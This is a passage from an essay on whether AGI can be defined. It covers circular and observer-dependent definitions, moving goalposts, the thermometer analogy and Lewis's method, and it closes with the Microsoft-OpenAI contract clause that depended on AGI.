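Vastola (2025) comes closest to making this charge in *What is intelligence?* He writes that one way to define intelligence is "to say that we know it when we see it", and calls that "the coward's way out". In jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a friend of the writer is happy to define AGI this way. He says "We'll know AGI when we see it" and mentions the obscenity case himself. An IEEE Spectrum article uses a version of the phrase as its title, and Turing Post uses another in a heading above a discussion of the Turing test.

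*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) makes much the same complaint, that a definition which uses human beings as its reference point is "entirely subjective from the human perspective". Leike and Hutter also used the words "entirely subjective", but about universal intelligence, whose formula doesn't refer to human beings.

None of these writers discusses abstraction in particular, so the charge against abstraction-based definitions has to be reconstructed. Roughly, it would be that someone defines intelligence as the capacity for abstraction and can't say what counts as abstracting, yet is sure that some machine doesn't do it. Ruthenis came close to this when he relied on a "vague felt-sense" that language models' ideas were stale.

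### Three complaints in one

A critic who quotes Stewart may mean that nobody has stated a criterion, that the verdict depends on who is judging, or that people change the criterion once a machine meets it. Most proposals don't have all three faults.

| Proposal | Is there a stated criterion? | What does the observer supply? | Has it changed after a machine met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Yes | The reference machine | No, and it sets no threshold |
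| Ruthenis's capacity for new abstractions | In part, since "new" is undefined | A sense of what is new | No |
| Ng's similarity measure | Yes | The critics who compare the examples | No |
| Chollet's formula | Yes | The tasks and their values | No |
| The ARC-AGI tests | Yes | Little, once the designers have chosen the puzzles | Two replacements so far, and another planned |
| OpenAI's charter | In part, since "most" is ambiguous | A way of counting work | No |
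| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Yes | Weights, and some of the grading | No |

The complaint that nobody has stated a criterion is the most serious, because without one there is nothing to check. It applies fully to the announcements of September 2026, but only partly to Ruthenis and the charter.

Dependence on an observer is more common than it sounds, and often less damaging. Whether chocolate is poisonous depends on who eats it, since it poisons dogs but is safe for people. Toxicology still isn't a matter of opinion, because a toxicologist can name the species. In the same way, two people who name their reference machine or their list of tasks can check each other's results. Problems arise when observers don't state what their judgement depends on. The psychologist Anna Ivanova told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker said AGI might never happen and another said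 it already had. They probably didn't disagree that much about what current machines do. In a *Nature* commentary reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. They explain what they mean by general intelligence, which is more than either panellist seems to have done, but a sceptic will still want to dispute which standards are reasonable.

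### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

People have long complained that the criterion keeps changing. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites Hofstadter's view that when machines reach abilities that had seemed uniquely human, people downgrade those abilities to mechanical ones and redraw the borders of "real intelligence". The article adds that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025 but barely made the news. A friend of its author thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman.

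At the extreme, intelligence becomes whatever machines can't yet do. Vastola calls this contrarian, and it is also useless as a definition, since no machine could ever meet it. He borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape and machine capability as water slowly rising over it. The water covered arithmetic long ago, and people can retreat uphill only until it reaches the highest peak.

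But people sometimes change a criterion because they have learned it was a bad one. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe (later one of the designers of the anytime test) described a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few standard types of question, such as number sequences with a missing term, and could do nothing else. This result gave anyone who had used IQ tests as a criterion for machine intelligence a good reason to stop.

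Chess is a less clear case. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence, and he was wrong. Newell and his colleagues had made a similar claim in 1958, but a little later they added a caution, quoted in the essay from MIRI, that there might be some trick to chess that was "as the wheel to the human leg", working very well without resembling what people do. Fast search turned out to be such a trick, so dropping chess as a criterion was consistent with what they had said beforehand.

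Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the MIRI essay, gives a similar example from driving. He thinks that in the 1960s he might have considered a car as capable as Google's a sign of AGI. He hadn't imagined that engineers would first map nearly every road and parking lot in great detail.

In each of these cases, the reason for dropping the criterion is how the machine succeeded, and a critic could have given that reason before any machine succeeded. A critic who argues only that the task can't have required intelligence because a machine has now done it has no such reason.

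Vastola would avoid the problem by treating intelligence as a matter of degree, which leaves no threshold for anyone to move. He accepts that even single cells then have a little intelligence. This suits a scientist who wants to compare systems, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether AGI has arrived.

### Getting started without a definition

Muehlhauser wrote that one of the most common objections MIRI heard was that AGI is too ill-defined to say much about. He answered that people often do useful work on something before they can define it precisely, and gave "number" and "self-driving car" as examples. People did arithmetic for thousands of years before Gottlob Frege, Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano defined the natural numbers in the 1880s. Engineers built cars that steered themselves without first deciding whether a car that follows a buried cable counted as self-driving.

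A rough idea can be enough to settle some cases. Muehlhauser imagined a "Kludge AI" that combined the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. He denied that it would have general intelligence, because it wouldn't necessarily be able to transfer what it learned in one area to another. He also admitted that his working definition was temporary, and expected to choose a new one within twenty years as AGI came closer.

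Vastola reports a similar argument about aeroplanes from the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. The Wright brothers' early flights covered tens and then hundreds of feet, and within a couple of years they were flying for tens of minutes. They never needed a precise definition of flying, and one probably wouldn't have helped. Vastola finds this reasonable, but still thinks that trying to define intelligence makes it clearer what people are looking for.

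The comparison with flight is more useful for judging progress than for judging whether the goal has been reached. The Wrights could measure their progress in feet and minutes, and even someone who denied that the machine was really flying could have taken the measurements. Intelligence has no agreed unit of this kind. A higher score on ARC-AGI-3 shows progress at ARC-AGI-3, and people who dispute the definition of intelligence also dispute how much that progress matters.

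In 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared the pursuit of AGI to driving to the Bay Area. Someone driving from New York doesn't need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins, because any reasonable boundary means driving west. The boundary matters only near the end, when the passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived. This would explain why "AGI" seemed clear enough to guide research for decades and then became hard to apply.

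This is a good defence of how people used the word in 2010, but it stops working as they get closer to the goal. It also assumes that everyone had the same goal. Two drivers who leave New York for San Francisco and San Diego can share a road for days before they find out that their destinations differ. Similarly, someone who wants machines that do most paid work and someone who wants machines that learn from very little experience could both have been pleased with the same language model in 2020.

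Precise definitions can mislead people too. *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, warns that scientific definitions of ambiguous terms can help research but give the public the wrong idea. If a laboratory adopts an undemanding technical definition of AGI and meets it, it can truthfully announce that it has achieved AGI, but most people who hear the announcement will think of the AGI they know from films.

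### Does intelligence need a common core?

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether a word needs a definition that states what all its instances share. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he asked what board games, card games, ball games and a child's solitary ball-throwing have in common. Competition, skill, luck and amusement are each present in some games and absent from others. He found no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities, like those in build, facial features and eye colour among members of a family.

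Suppose four systems each have three of these four abilities: abstraction, planning, quick learning and language use. The first lacks abstraction, the second planning, the third quick learning and the fourth language use. Any two systems share two abilities, but no ability belongs to all four. People might sensibly call all four systems intelligent. Defining intelligence as the capacity for abstraction would exclude the first, even though it has as many of the abilities as the others.

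If intelligence is like this, there is no definition to find, and nobody should be embarrassed at not having one. English speakers ordinarily recognise games without using a rule for what counts as a game, and children learn to do this from examples.

Family resemblance describes how people use a word, however, and gives little help when they disagree about a case. Someone still has to choose which resemblances count, as with Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem. Wittgenstein accepted that people can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose. For example, a tax office that charges less for games than for toys needs a boundary, and it can publish the one it chooses, though it can't claim to have discovered it.

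### When a circle does no harm

The history of the thermometer, as the philosopher Hasok Chang tells it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), suggests that an abstraction-based definition of intelligence can begin with people's impressions of who is intelligent and still improve on them.

At first, people could judge heat only by how things felt. The earliest instruments had no numbers. Air or liquid moved along a tube, and people trusted the movement because it mostly agreed with their sensations. Later, people began using the instruments to correct those sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. An instrument gives one reading for the bowl, and people came to trust that reading over what they felt.

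Scientists faced a worse circle when they tried to measure temperature in numbers. A mercury thermometer divides the distance between the freezing and boiling points of water into equal steps, which assumes that mercury expands evenly as it warms. A scientist can't check that without already knowing the temperature. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26, although all three agreed at 0 and 100.

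In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way round this. He tested whether each kind of thermometer gave consistent readings when he varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the type of glass. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different glass gave different readings, whereas air thermometers still agreed even when he changed the density of the air inside. He could therefore reject one instrument and keep another without knowing the true temperature. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which each standard helps to build a better one that can then correct it.

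A circular definition is harmless if the later standard can overrule the earlier one and passes checks that don't depend on the earlier one. Boring's tests met neither condition, because he explained away low scores by surgeons and accepted new tests only if they agreed with the old ones.

ARC-AGI-3 does better, since its designers chose the games by watching people play but score the results by counting moves. But it has trouble with Regnault's check. The harness is rather like the glass, a part of the apparatus that shouldn't affect the result much, yet changing it moved GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Testers would need to explain the difference or agree on a harness before treating either number as a measurement of Astra.

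Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity. Scientists could get instruments built on different principles to agree, and the readings fitted simple laws about gases and heat. Intelligence might not be a single quantity. If good tests of it keep ranking machines in different orders, they may be measuring several things, in which case refining them will not produce one scale.

### Defining three words at once

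Some of the circular definitions in this subject involve several terms. An abstraction keeps what is relevant to a goal, a system has a goal if it pursues an outcome intelligently, and intelligence is the capacity for abstraction. None of these definitions explains anything to a newcomer on its own. The philosopher David Lewis showed in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) that we can define all the terms in such a group together, without circularity.

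Lewis later illustrated the method with a detective who says that three people, X, Y and Z, carried out a murder. The detective describes what each of them did, including their dealings with the other two. The listeners don't know who X is, but they can work it out if exactly one trio fits the whole story.

The method has three steps:

1. Write down a theory that uses the unfamiliar words, as one long sentence: T(abstraction, goal, intelligence). All the other words in it must be ones that people already understand.
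2. Replace the unfamiliar words with variables and say that something fits them: there are an x, a y and a z such that T(x, y, z).
3. Define abstraction as the x, goal as the y and intelligence as the z in the only trio that makes the sentence true.

A small theory of this kind might run as follows. There is a process x that shortens a system's observations and keeps whatever helps the system bring about y. There is an outcome y that the system still brings about by other routes when somebody blocks the usual one. There is a capacity z that lets a system use x to bring about a new y after little experience. A newcomer can follow this theory because "observation", "outcome" and "route" are ordinary words, and it doesn't contain "abstraction", "goal" or "intelligence".

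The requirement that only one trio fit is hard to meet. In Lewis's 1970 paper, the terms name nothing if no trio fits or if more than one does, and many processes would fit the role of x. A system could shorten its observations by forming concepts, by keeping statistics, or by storing a compressed record of everything it has seen. The detective's story has the same weakness if it fits half the guests. Adding details to the theory would rule out some candidates. For example, it could require that x also let a system understand how the bridge of a song relates to a bridge over a river. But with enough such details, the theory might fit only human beings, or nothing.

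People also disagree about the theory. Bruiger would add that y must matter to the system's survival, while Legg and Hutter would leave x out. Each could follow Lewis's steps and reach a non-circular definition that differs from the others'. Lewis's method therefore avoids circularity but doesn't settle which definition is right. It does make part of the question empirical, because researchers can investigate whether the same process plays the role of x in people, crows and language models.

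### Describing and praising

There may be another reason better tests don't end the argument. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Health" is another, since calling someone healthy describes their body and also says that it is in a good state. If "intelligent" works this way, people who define it are partly deciding which abilities deserve admiration.

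They find such decisions throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work and so treats other work as less important. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" asks a machine to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to test than mental ones. It set out to provide a neutral common language but recommended including tasks that people value, even when those tasks are hard to measure.

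Defining intelligence by abstraction is also a choice of this kind. It favours people who are good at ignoring particulars, such as physicists, over those who are good at noticing them, such as a nurse who sees that one patient doesn't look right today. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a possible argument against building any humanlike process into a definition of AGI. It is an open question whether a machine needs such a process to match what people do, and a definition shouldn't settle it in advance. The same argument applies to abstraction, because if intelligence is defined as abstraction, nobody can discover an intelligent machine that works in some other way.

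Measurement is still useful when values are involved. A doctor and a Deaf patient may disagree about whether deafness is a defect and still agree on the quietest sound the patient can hear. Similarly, two people can agree that a machine finished a game in fewer moves than most people need and disagree about whether that should be called "intelligent". More results will help them compare the machine's performance with people's, but may not help at all in settling that disagreement.

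The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts "essentially contested" if competent users will go on disputing them however much they learn. Democracy and art are standard examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies the idea to AGI, noting that "intelligence" expresses approval, has many parts and is open to revision in light of new cases, and that the rival camps know they are in a dispute and use this to their advantage. Gallie also required the parties to recognise some shared model, as rival artists might all look back to the same masters. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets this condition, and concludes only that evidence about what machines can do won't end the dispute by itself.

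That prediction has held up so far. People kept arguing after a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, though the score changed what they argued about. Still, disputes that look permanent can end when one side's definition proves more useful, as happened with temperature. Thirty years of arguing about AGI isn't long enough to rule that out.

### Should researchers give up the goal?

If people can't agree on what AGI is, perhaps they should stop aiming at it, as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The shared word creates an illusion of consensus, and vague concepts lead to experiments that can't fail. Researchers present choices about values as technical ones, and adopt goals because of luck or money rather than merit. They also rely on a tool's generality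 to put off deciding what it is for, and they leave out people and disciplines that should have a say.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues pay particular attention to "generality", listing eight things it can mean in machine learning, including the variety of a system's tasks, the variety of its data, and whether the data is new to it. A system could be general in one sense but not another, so researchers who praise a model's generality may mean different things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many specific goals, set by a wider range of people, instead of one big goal.

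They are also sceptical of ARC, the most serious attempt to turn an idea of general intelligence into a test. They think that Chollet's rule of choosing tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines produces, in practice, one more heavily publicised benchmark for laboratories to chase. The competition over ARC-AGI-3 partly supports this view, though it also revealed things about memory and harnesses that a less famous test might not have.

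Supporters of the goal can point to how language models developed. For years, researchers built separate systems for specific goals such as translating, summarising and answering questions. Then models trained on general text outperformed many of those systems at their own tasks. Researchers who refused to pursue a goal as vague as generality might have missed this advance.

They can also object to the replacement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" as the goal if a single unifying one proves useful, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. One difference is that, until recently, an announcement that AGI had been achieved could have had an effect like voiding a contract, and nobody is likely to announce that the goal of benefiting human beings has been achieved.

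### A contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The definition in OpenAI's charter was the obvious one to use, but "most economically valuable work" is hard to apply even when no contract depends on it.

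The parties to an undisclosed 2023 agreement tried to define AGI more concretely. According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, they agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. But an accountant can't check whether a company's systems could earn that much. Someone has to forecast it, and two honest forecasters might differ by tens of billions of dollars.

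Somebody therefore had to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and for years only OpenAI could (Fortune, 2025). Observers thought it might use this power to put pressure on Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion by then and reportedly worried about a premature declaration. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who wrote any given definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result, who checks it from outside and who can revise it. In this case, OpenAI both certified the result and stood to gain from it, and nobody outside the company had to check its decision.

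The companies changed this in October 2025. OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until the panel did so, and would have access to models and products, including ones made after AGI, through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

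A panel is a sensible answer to the complaint that the verdict depends on the observer, because the observers are named and have no stake in the outcome. But it doesn't supply a criterion. The announcement didn't explain how the experts would decide, a question Scientific American raised at the time. Even conscientious experts who each define intelligence differently can settle the dispute between the companies by vote, but we wouldn't learn much about the machine from the result.

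This uncertainty can greatly change what a contract is worth. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one company pays another $1 billion at the end of each year for five years, but stops permanently if a panel declares AGI. If the chance of a declaration is 10% a year, the expected total is about $3.69 billion. If it is 30%, the total is about $1.94 billion. Two companies could agree completely about what the machines can do and still value the contract more than $1.7 billion apart because they disagree about how likely the panel is to declare AGI.

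Microsoft and OpenAI got rid of the problem on 27 April 2026. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, its licence lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Quartz (2026) gives the share as 20% and explains that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what each side owes. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies. These are the latest terms the companies have announced.

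Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the three months to the end of September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That same quarter, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have required the panel to examine GPT-6 Astra, which did almost perfectly on unfamiliar games but much less well on complex professional tasks. Under the April 2026 terms, the companies did not have to settle whether it was AGI.
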